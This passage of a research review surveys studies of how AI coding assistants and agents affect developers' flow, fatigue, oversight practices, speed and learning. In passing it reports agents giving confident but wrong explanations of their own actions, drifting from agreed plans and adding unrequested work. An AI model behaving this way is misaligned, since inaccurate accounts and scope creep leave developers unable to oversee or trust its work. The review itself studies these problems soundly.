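The two surveys' averages, 3.36 and 3.02, can't be compared directly, because 3 means "AI makes no difference" in the first survey and "neither agree nor disagree" in the second. It is fairer to compare the share of respondents who thought AI made things worse. In April 2025, about 20 percent of Vella and Blincoe's respondents said it had a negative effect on flow. In the summer of 2026, 54 percent of Mali and colleagues' respondents rated deep focus lower with AI than without it. The gap between the surveys is still large, though smaller than it appears from the averages.

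Part of the difference between the two surveys' results probably comes from the wording. Suppose an engineer forgets how to convert a time zone, and Copilot suggests the line before she opens a browser. She has kept concentrating without interruption, so AI has improved her flow by Vella and Blincoe's definition. But she may not have been absorbed enough to lose track of time, so she wouldn't necessarily report more deep focus to Mali and colleagues. The answer format matters too. Vella and Blincoe's respondents gave the effect of AI one rating, while Mali and colleagues' respondents filled in a row for "AI" directly above a row for "No AI", which may have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast.

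The tools had also changed in between. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37 percent of respondents used AI agents at work daily in April 2026, compared with 14 percent in its 2025 survey. By the summer, developers in JetBrains Research's survey estimated that agents wrote about 47 percent of their code on average. According to the theories of attention, waiting several minutes for an agent should harm absorption more than judging a suggested line does. Vella and Blincoe found weak evidence for this. Complaints about flow increased while the share of engineers using Cursor, an editor built around AI, rose from 16 to 29 percent, but Vella and Blincoe didn't report whether the engineers who switched tools were the ones who complained.

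The samples differ as well. Vella and Blincoe surveyed only professionals, and nine companies forwarded the invitation to their engineering teams. Mali and colleagues recruited through a university mailing list in the United States, blogging platforms for developers, and communities on Reddit, Discord and Slack. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same engineers both questions and which tools they had used that week. Until someone does, the change in tools is a plausible reason for the gap, but the two surveys don't show that flow has declined since 2025.

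### What people remember and who replies

Both surveys, like the essays, rely on people's memories of months of work. Vella and Blincoe point out that memorable or recent events may influence people's answers too much, and that people's standards shift. An engineer who has got used to interruptions, for example, may no longer mention them.

People can also miss changes in their own behaviour. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 62 developers whether AI had changed how often they switched context. Fifty-three percent noticed no change, 26 percent thought they switched more often and 21 percent less often. The study also used two years of code-editor records, ending in 2024, to count how often each of 800 other developers returned to the editor from another window. Among developers who had taken up JetBrains' AI assistant, the monthly count rose by about six each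 month, making it roughly 150 higher by the end of the two years. Among those who never used that assistant, it fell by almost eight each month.

The records came from different people, so they don't prove that the 62 were wrong. Returning to the editor is also a rough measure of attention, since an engineer might open a browser to look up something about the same problem. But the records give a reason to doubt small changes in reported interruption, such as the difference in task switching that Mali and colleagues found. Developers can also misjudge speed. Vella and Blincoe cite a trial in which developers estimated that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

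In Mali and colleagues' survey, nine people who had never programmed with AI rated it anyway, and the researchers analysed their answers separately. The nine expected AI to make most things worse, and their answers to the 26 statements followed broadly the same pattern as those of people who had used it. Ratings like these can therefore come partly from AI's reputation. However, the nine also expected to fix far fewer bugs and switch tasks less with AI, while people who had used it reported about the same amount of bug fixing and more switching, so reputation alone doesn't explain the users' ratings. With only nine people in the comparison group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

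Asking people about their work soon after they do it reduces memory errors. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 22 professional developers at the software company SAP recorded when each task began and ended over three ordinary working days, and rated its cognitive load and their productivity. This resembles Csikszentmihalyi's pager method, though the developers rated whole tasks rather than random moments. In tasks that were mainly development, they attributed mental load to interacting with the AI, while how productive they felt depended on the quality of its output. That would explain how an engineer can find a day with AI both tiring and productive. The developers mainly used Copilot, so the result may not hold for agents, and they didn't rate flow.

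Open recruitment can also skew a survey's sample. Vella and Blincoe included only people who were using AI at the time, which left out engineers who had tried it and given up, so they describe their 84 percent as a share of "continuing users". People who had become disillusioned may also have ignored the second questionnaire. Both gaps would make the results look better than they should. Mali and colleagues' survey could be biased in either direction, since an online invitation to compare programming with and without AI might attract enthusiasts or people who are angry about AI.

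A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, which covers a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers, quotes the organisers' warning that people who already use and care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. JetBrains Research tries to correct for such imbalances by setting regional quotas and weighting answers, so that its sample better matches the world's developers in employment, programming language and familiarity with the company's own products. This makes its estimate of how much code agents write more trustworthy than one from a survey open to anyone with the link, but it still relies on respondents' own estimates.

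Some of the replies to an open survey may not come from developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, received 492 submissions through social media and referrals, and offered valid respondents six dollars. They kept 124. Most of the rest had been completed implausibly fast, and five contained statements that a bot or language model had written them. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:". Mali and colleagues paid nobody, which gave people less reason to cheat, but their respondents were anonymous, so they couldn't confirm anyone's job or rule out duplicates.

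### Fatigue and satisfaction in 2026

The largest surveys of 2026 mostly measure how much developers use AI and what they think of the tools. In January, JetBrains Research (2026) asked more than 10,000 developers how satisfied they were with products such as Claude Code and Copilot. A developer can be satisfied with Claude Code and still miss writing code, so high satisfaction scores wouldn't contradict the losses that Orosz or Danjou describe.

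Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, studied the experience of supervision more directly. For *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, they surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Some participants described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI had experienced this fatigue at some point, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

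According to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, 18 percent of people in software engineering and development reported brain fry, compared with 26 percent in marketing and about 9 percent in management and leadership. People often compare supervising agents with management. The low figure for managers might mean that managing people is less tiring than managing agents, but managers may simply use fewer AI tools.

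These results fit the idea that checking on many agents strains attention, but they don't establish that most engineers are exhausted. More than four in five software workers reported no brain fry, even though the question covered any time in the past. The people overseeing several agents may also have had heavier workloads to begin with, especially since Bedard told Axios that the problem was appearing among "really high performers". Some patterns of AI use can help reduce burnout, the researchers write in an extract reproduced in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026).

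Frustration follows a similar pattern. Sonar's 2026 survey found that developers still spent about 24 percent of their week on toil, meaning work that saps productivity or adds frustration. AI had reduced some kinds of toil, but developers now spent more of that time correcting and rewriting unreliable AI-generated code. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so this finding suits its business, but it agrees with Vella and Blincoe's result that effort is moving from creating code to verifying it.

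Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026 provides the most detailed figures on how people feel about supervising agents, because all 203 people in the final sample used them. Eighty-three percent of respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload, and 72 percent that agents made coding more enjoyable. Yet 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload and also found at least five of the activities this demanding.

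They most often found it demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written (59 percent), track changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent), and deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57 percent). The difficulty of tracking changes resembles losing track, which Mali and colleagues measured, and it rarely arises when an engineer changes twenty lines by hand.

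The 63 percent is much higher than the 18 percent with brain fry, but the two figures measure different things. A demanding task isn't necessarily exhausting, and flow requires tasks that use all of a person's skill. An engineer might enjoy working out whether an agent has handled two simultaneous payments correctly and still rate the task as extremely demanding.

Even so, respondents who found supervision more demanding tended to be less satisfied. For example, those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work agreed more strongly that agents had reduced their job satisfaction (a correlation of 0.34) and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. Wu and colleagues found few such links with enjoyment. These are correlations in a single survey, and people who are already unhappy at work may rate everything as more demanding.

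About a quarter of respondents said that they enjoyed coding more because of agents but found their work less satisfying. Both can be true, although some respondents may have answered carelessly. An engineer could enjoy watching an agent build in ten minutes what used to take her a day, yet miss the satisfaction of having solved something difficult. If researchers asked only whether developers enjoy using AI, they would count her as content. One respondent wrote that moving from writing code to mostly reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

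## What interviews show about the work of supervising agents

Researchers have studied the daily work of supervising agents by asking developers to describe it step by step and, in one case, by watching them do it. They have learned more about that work this way than from survey ratings, which can show how many engineers find supervision demanding but little about what they do.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day for professional work, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers work at Microsoft, and 12 participants worked at the same company. The researchers hadn't planned this. It happened because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The other five participants described similar experiences.

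### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers did four kinds of oversight work: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it during the run, and reviewing the result afterwards. This order partly reflects the interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run.

Setting controls means limiting the agent before giving it any task. For the spending limit, the engineer might block access to live customer records and write in the agent's standing instructions that days are counted in the customer's time zone. One participant called such an instruction file "the most important asset" and constantly improved it. Another kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A third used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives, and a fourth had no choice because another team had set up the agent.

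In joint planning, the developer and the agent revise a plan until it matches what the developer wants. Participants asked why a design needed two classes, for example, or wrote the central piece of code themselves and let the agent build around it. They also divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One participant learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, did not retain it, and hours later made a different one in another part.

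Participants found it hard to judge how much to spell out for the agent. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes exactly that stop into the program, whereas a developer would add a setting for how long to stop. Similarly, an agent might write a payment limit of 500 directly into the code in three places, although anyone who has worked with payments would expect the limit to change.

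Participants rarely monitored agents during a run, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the tasks were so small. The agent finished quickly, and the developer could check the short result for mistakes. Other remarks suggest that watching also helped little. One participant found that agents gave a confident but wrong explanation of their actions about 10 percent of the time. Another found that correcting a misdirected agent didn't work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If the developer has to start again anyway, finding the mistake halfway through saves very little time in a five-minute run but much more in a three-hour run.

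A year later, 57 percent of the agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Longer tasks may have made monitoring more worthwhile by then. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because people don't divide their time neatly between watching and not watching.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers. Each brought a task from a current project, shared their screen and thought aloud for about 40 minutes, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised. The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots. That framework has a stage for monitoring, but the developers added a separate one for waiting, when they turned to something else. One used it to plan work for another agent, and another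 sometimes watched YouTube. A third read the agent's output for a bit, went away, came back, and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong. If asked whether they monitor agents, that developer could truthfully answer either "yes" or "mostly no". The participants may also have watched more closely than they do alone, because they were thinking aloud for an audience.

Park and colleagues found another difference from Sheridan's framework, in which supervisors finish a cycle by learning from it and so improve their own understanding. The developers instead wrote the lesson into a file for the agent, and did so only sometimes. Writing a lesson down for the agent gives a developer less reason to remember it.

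Participants in the 2025 interviews talked most about review. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them in meetings to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Several found agents' code slow to read because they hadn't written it, and one spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Corrections brought further work. If the engineer asks the agent to fix the time zone, it may also change the code that makes the second payment wait, so she has to check both again.

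An agent may ask permission to run a command that deletes data or sends customer records to an outside service, and a later review of the finished code may not reveal either action. Wu and colleagues found that developers who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful about these requests. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and tire of the requests.

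### Four shortcuts in review

Few developers can read everything closely, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts their participants used instead. The researchers regard these as necessary adaptations to the workload, not laziness. They didn't measure how many mistakes each shortcut lets through, but the spending limit shows how each could fail.

Developers often treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done. One participant read the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. This shortcut fails if the agent departs from the plan. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which developers complained that agents changed the criteria as they went or added work nobody had requested. The shortcut also fails when the agent follows a faulty plan exactly. For example, a plan that resets the limit "at midnight" can look complete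 even though it doesn't specify the time zone.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One participant argued that nobody needs to read the code at all if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the customer wants. The argument is sound, but its condition is very hard to meet. The test for two simultaneous payments exists only because the engineer noticed the problem while reading the code. A team that had stopped reading code would have had to think of it some other way.

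A third habit was skimming. One participant looked over the name and inputs of every function before submitting a change. If a function seemed out of place, the participant asked the agent whether it was needed. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. These checks can reveal a missing or unnecessary component, but they would not reveal a "greater than or equal to" where the code needs "greater than", because the function's name and inputs would still be right. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51 percent of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

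Finally, developers tended to trust the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another had to trust the model about a library they had never used. Developers who do this check less carefully where they are least able to notice a mistake. One participant gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. But both agents may make the same wrong assumption, as may also happen when one agent reviews another's work.

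Experienced users know about these risks. *Hedwig* (2026), a project on controlling how independently agents work, surveyed 21 of them. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns, and 12 named gradually losing their own understanding. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones. They may have judged that more interruptions wouldn't help them understand the code better.

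### Running several agents at once

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Half of them were doctoral interns. On average, participants spent about 49 percent of their coding time with one AI session, 45 percent with several, and 6 percent without AI.

Participants usually started a second agent because they disliked waiting for the first. One recalled a well-known cartoon about programmers who are idle while their code compiles. With five or six agents running, that participant was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and said the work felt like "full-time coding again". Another felt like a quarterback while running three sessions and found the work a little more tiring.

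Long and colleagues group what these developers did into five practices. They planned which tasks could run side by side, isolated the agents so that two didn't edit the same code, kept logs of what each had done, monitored them all from one place if possible, and decided which needed help first. Mistakes in any of these practices wasted time. One participant let agents do overlapping work and found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks in sequence. Another had forgotten what they told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but developers often missed them, which could leave an agent idle until someone noticed.

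The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that supports these practices. It shows which tasks would change the same file, summarises what each agent has done, and marks agents that have finished or need an answer. In August they tested it with 16 developers from the company, nearly all of whom described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel. Each participant spent up to 20 minutes each on a dating app and a shopping app, using the tool for one of them. The researchers varied which app came first and which one participants used the tool for. Each app had six tasks, including two that affected the same file and two that depended on each other.

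| Measure (average unless stated) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tracking every agent took mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Switching between agents disrupted focus (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
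| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

Participants completed tasks 63 percent faster with the tool, and the differences in effort, disruption and noticing were statistically significant. The other three differences were not, though a study of 16 people could easily miss a small improvement. In terms of the fan-out calculation, the tool seems to have shortened the time a person needs to catch up with each agent. It helped much less with judging whether an agent was doing the right thing. When the researchers asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference.

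Some participants also missed the effort that the tool saved them. Two said that piecing together by hand what each agent was doing helped them remember it better. Another described relying on the tool as "giving up my internal representation". One of the two people who didn't prefer the tool said they ended up "not thinking as hard". A fifth compared the change to an engineer becoming a manager, who follows the goals but knows less of the detail when an agent runs into trouble. So an engineer could feel less scattered with such a tool but understand the code less well.

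The 63 percent is weak evidence about a full working day. Nobody had to review or merge code, and the researchers checked that the changes existed, not how good they were. Twenty minutes is also too short to show what someone forgets overnight. Some of the measured benefit may have come from the five-minute video about the practices that participants watched before using the tool. But six of the eight people who began with the tool said they applied what they had learned when they worked without it, which would have improved their results there and made the tool's measured benefit smaller.

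### Who does the work and who answers for it

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied how the division of work had changed within a year. They began with blog posts and other accounts from 2025 by four well-known programmers who had adopted agents early: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. The researchers sorted each paragraph of these accounts by who did what.

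All four programmers set the goals, chose the architecture and judged the results themselves, while their agents researched, wrote code and ran tests. The programmers disagreed about how closely to read the code. Ronacher reviewed every line. Steinberger wrote that he no longer read most of it, though he knew how the parts fitted together. Both considered themselves responsible for the outcome.

Ververs and colleagues used these accounts to predict how developers would divide 15 tasks between themselves and agents. They added four tasks where the accounts were unclear. In August and September 2026, they asked developers to rate who should do each task, from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). They kept 242 responses, 171 of them from regular users of coding agents. The table shows the regular users' answers for some of the tasks.

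| Task | Early adopters in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what counts as acceptable use of AI | Human | 1.40 | Human |
| Making the final judgement that a change is ready | Human | 1.71 | Human |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | Human | 1.88 | Human |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | Human | 2.12 | Human |
| Deciding when and why to refactor | Human | 2.13 | Human |
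| Judging which information matters for a task | Human | 2.75 | Shared |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | Shared | 3.01 | Shared |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | Human | 3.21 | Shared |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | Agent | 3.72 | Agent |
| Making mechanical changes and fixes | Agent | 4.01 | Agent |
| Building throwaway prototypes | Agent | 4.17 | Agent |

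Judging which information matters and splitting up the work were the only tasks that moved from human to shared. Ververs and colleagues attribute this to agents getting better at handling context and planning. The developers interviewed in 2025 had kept the pieces of work small partly so that they could check them. Now 43 percent of users would leave the splitting mainly or entirely to the agent, so the agent's choices affect how well a person can check its work.

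Users were split on review, with 36 percent assigning it mainly to people, 36 percent mainly to agents, and the rest to both equally. But 86 percent reserved the final judgement mainly or entirely for a person. Many developers therefore seem happy for an agent to look for faults as long as a human decides whether the change is ready. If that person relies on the agent's list of faults, though, they won't know about any the agent missed.

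These results don't directly measure a change in practice, because they compare four experts' writing, as the researchers interpreted it, with other people's opinions about who *should* do each task. The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63 percent of those who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents in Germany and elsewhere gave similar answers, which makes a national bias less likely, but people interested in AI may still have been more likely to reply. The 69 respondents who didn't regularly use agents gave more of the work to people, rating writing and checking code 2.41, compared with 3.72 among regular users. Experience with agents may make developers more willing to delegate, or developers who are already willing to delegate may be more likely to take up agents.

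Both groups agreed about accountability. Ververs and colleagues asked whether a developer whose agent writes defective code should be held just as accountable as if they had written it themselves. Ninety percent of users and 94 percent of non-users said yes. Most also accepted that such a defect can come from the AI tool, human error or both. They evidently think a developer is accountable for the agent's mistakes even when the developer didn't cause them.

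The agreement is impressive, but only on a general principle. Respondents couldn't say how much responsibility should fall on a manager who set an impossible deadline, a colleague who approved the change or the company that made the agent. Their answers also can't show whom an employer blames after a real failure.

The principle may be hard to follow. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents generate. Many engineers probably accept responsibility for code they don't expect to read in full. Engineering managers have long done the same, but their safeguards were designed for code that its author understood. This may partly explain why all ten engineers in the Danish interviews voiced anxiety about answering for AI's work.

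### Whether supervision has skills and pleasures of its own

Supervising an agent well clearly takes some skill. The developers Park and colleagues studied on Reddit listed what an agent must leave alone as well as what it should build, or had the agent question them until it found the gaps in their plan. An interviewee in 2025 relied on a sense of what agents usually get wrong and what they nearly always get right. Turning intentions into a form that agents can use reliably is a new core engineering competence, according to Ververs and colleagues. The habits that the participants carried over from ParallelPilot suggest that people can learn at least some of this skill quickly.

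None of these studies tested whether practised supervisors catch more mistakes than new ones. Developers also disagree on how closely to supervise agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2 percent for differences between the kinds of work. Developers may have good reasons to differ, such as safer codebases or better tests, but an established craft would probably have clearer rules about which work needs close supervision.

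Some supervision skills may also go out of date quickly. In 2025, a good supervisor knew how to choose the right information for an agent and divide work into reviewable pieces. These are the two tasks that users now want to share with the agent, so an engineer who spent that year mastering them has less of an advantage than she expected. Knowing why two simultaneous payments can both go through will probably stay useful for longer, and she could have learned that by writing code.

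Developers also describe enjoying parts of the work. One of the Reddit users finished planning with a very clear understanding of the feature, having solved many of its problems before any code existed. Another liked reading the code and talking with the model while it worked, because this kept them engaged. That sounds closer to flow than checking several terminals does.

Many developers may want to solve tasks together with an agent. Ververs and colleagues described two styles of work. In one, the developer hands over a task and judges the result. In the other, the developer and the agent solve it together, which requires the developer's continuous attention. For an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements, 78 percent of users leaned towards working together, and about a third did so even for a familiar task that was easy to check. Among users who had programmed in pairs with both people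 and agents, about as many had reached their best mutual understanding with an agent as with a person.

The same survey asked people to describe in their own words how they would like to work with an agent. One respondent, who regarded software as a craft, found that judging an agent's code quickly became "boring, repetitive" and ended in approving whatever the agent reported as working. Another had been coding for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line. A third worked out the whole goal without the agent's help and then used it almost as a typist, which brought "the satisfaction of coding too". Only 14 of the 154 answers included personal preferences like these. The other 140 people may have had such preferences too, since the question asked when they would want each style of working and why, which invites practical reasons.

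The interviews can't show whether most engineers would come to enjoy supervising. Across Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews and both of Long and colleagues' studies, people at Microsoft filled 42 of the 47 places. Dhanorkar and colleagues deliberately chose heavy users, and they note that most of their participants had generous budgets for running agents. An engineer who tried agents for a month, hated the work and went back to writing code would not have qualified for any of these studies. Ververs and colleagues did include people who don't use agents, but eight of them refused to say how they would like to work with one.

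## What experiments show about speed, understanding and learning

People in surveys and interviews have already chosen how to use AI, so researchers can't use their answers to separate the effects of the tools from differences between the people who choose them. Researchers can do this with experiments that randomly assign who works with AI. They have tested speed, understanding and learning this way, though mostly over an hour or two and often with tools that engineers have since replaced.

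### Whether AI makes engineers faster

In early experiments, developers were more productive with AI. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises a laboratory study in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster with an assistant, and field experiments at three large companies in which 4,867 developers completed about 26 percent more tasks. These experiments tested autocomplete or chat, not agents.

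METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and mostly used the editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

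One plausible reason is that these developers already knew their code well. Someone who has spent five years on a payment system might write the twenty lines for a spending limit faster than she could explain the system's peculiarities to an AI. But the trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and its main result is now out of date.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18 percent less time with AI. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time. Both estimates have uncertainty ranges that include no effect, and the range for the returning developers ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

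METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. It saves her 26 percent overall, but if she holds back those two, the trial will measure a saving of only 10 percent. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

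Agents also make it harder to say how long a task takes. If an agent works on a change for 12 minutes while the engineer does something else, and she then spends 4 minutes checking it, the change could be counted as taking 16 minutes or 4. Some developers told METR that this made their time difficult to report.

Less direct evidence suggests larger gains in 2026. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced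 work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated how long the work would take.

These findings make it likely that agents now save many engineers a good deal of time, but nobody has measured the saving well. People's own estimates are a poor substitute for measurement. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) gave a median estimate of a threefold speed-up. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest increase in the value of their work.

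The time an agent saves also depends on how carefully the engineer checks its work. In the company case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 people described how they had lost time with coding agents, and 18 percent of them mentioned checking the output. An engineer can save more time by checking less, but she then knows less about the code.

### Understanding as a by-product

The engineer who built the spending limit by hand had to learn how the company charges cards to write the code. Starr and colleagues write that creating code and understanding it are "no longer naturally coupled". An engineer can still study an agent's change, but that is now a separate job that uses up some of the time the agent saved.

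Storey, one of the authors, calls the missing understanding "cognitive debt". In her account of software health, technical debt is in the code, intent debt is in the documents and other artefacts around it, and cognitive debt is in the people. As cognitive debt builds up across a team, people's mental models of the software become less adequate, and they find it harder to reason about the software or change it safely. Tests don't reveal this debt, since a program can work perfectly while nobody knows why. The missing understanding may never matter for a prototype that the team throws away, but the team may need it on a Saturday night if the limit on the payment form starts refusing every customer.

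In a 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, 24 people programmed with and without GitHub Copilot. Twelve tried to repair code that Copilot had generated, and all 12 found this harder than repairing their own code. Three never finished the task because debugging took so long. A current agent would probably have fixed those faults itself, so later experiments have looked at what people understand when the AI succeeds.

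### Learning something new with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One was a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. A randomly chosen half had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. The control group had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

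The AI group scored about 50 percent and the control group about 65 percent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67 percent, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points comes to about 15 percentage points. Researchers often express such gaps as an effect size:

*d* = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Here *d* was 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the control group would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70 percent of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI users therefore learned less and, on average, saved little or no time.

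The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The typical member of the control group had run into three errors while programming, and the typical AI user only one. Many of the control group's errors involved the ideas about Trio that the quiz covered, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving them. This fits older psychological research on "desirable difficulties", which found that practice that feels harder often produces more lasting knowledge. An assistant removes many of those difficulties because people want it to.

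Typing the code made no noticeable difference. AI users who copied out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. This suggests that engineers used to learn from working out what to write, and that they could in principle do this with an AI too. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and found six ways of working:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
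|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

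The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the control group, while the 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent. But the 86 percent comes from two people, and everyone chose their own way of working, so the people who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The results don't establish that engineers can delegate the writing and lose nothing if they ask good questions afterwards.

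The participants had no reason to care about Trio once they had been paid, and took the quiz minutes after finishing. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because they require even less participation than a chat assistant. The control group did better at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them "mostly junior".

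### Understanding code that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a larger board and unusual rules. Randomly chosen students worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend the game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button and another way to win.

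The agent users built more accurate games and finished sooner than the chatbot users, but they scored much lower on the questions, with an effect size above 0.8. They did only slightly better at extending the game, even though they started from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse, so their better code had roughly made up for knowing less about it.

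Agent users who reviewed changes carefully did better on the questions, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for the six who let changes through automatically by typing their next request. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the usual ways of reviewing an agent's work may never replace writing code as a source of understanding. Seven students are too few to establish that, but it fits the experience of Newport's commenter, who could barely explain a bug fix after days of checking it.

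The agent also hid differences in skill. Chatbot users who already knew more about web development built better games. Among agent users, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the first version of the game, although it still predicted how well they understood the code. A manager who sees only finished work would therefore find it hard to tell which engineers could cope if something went wrong.

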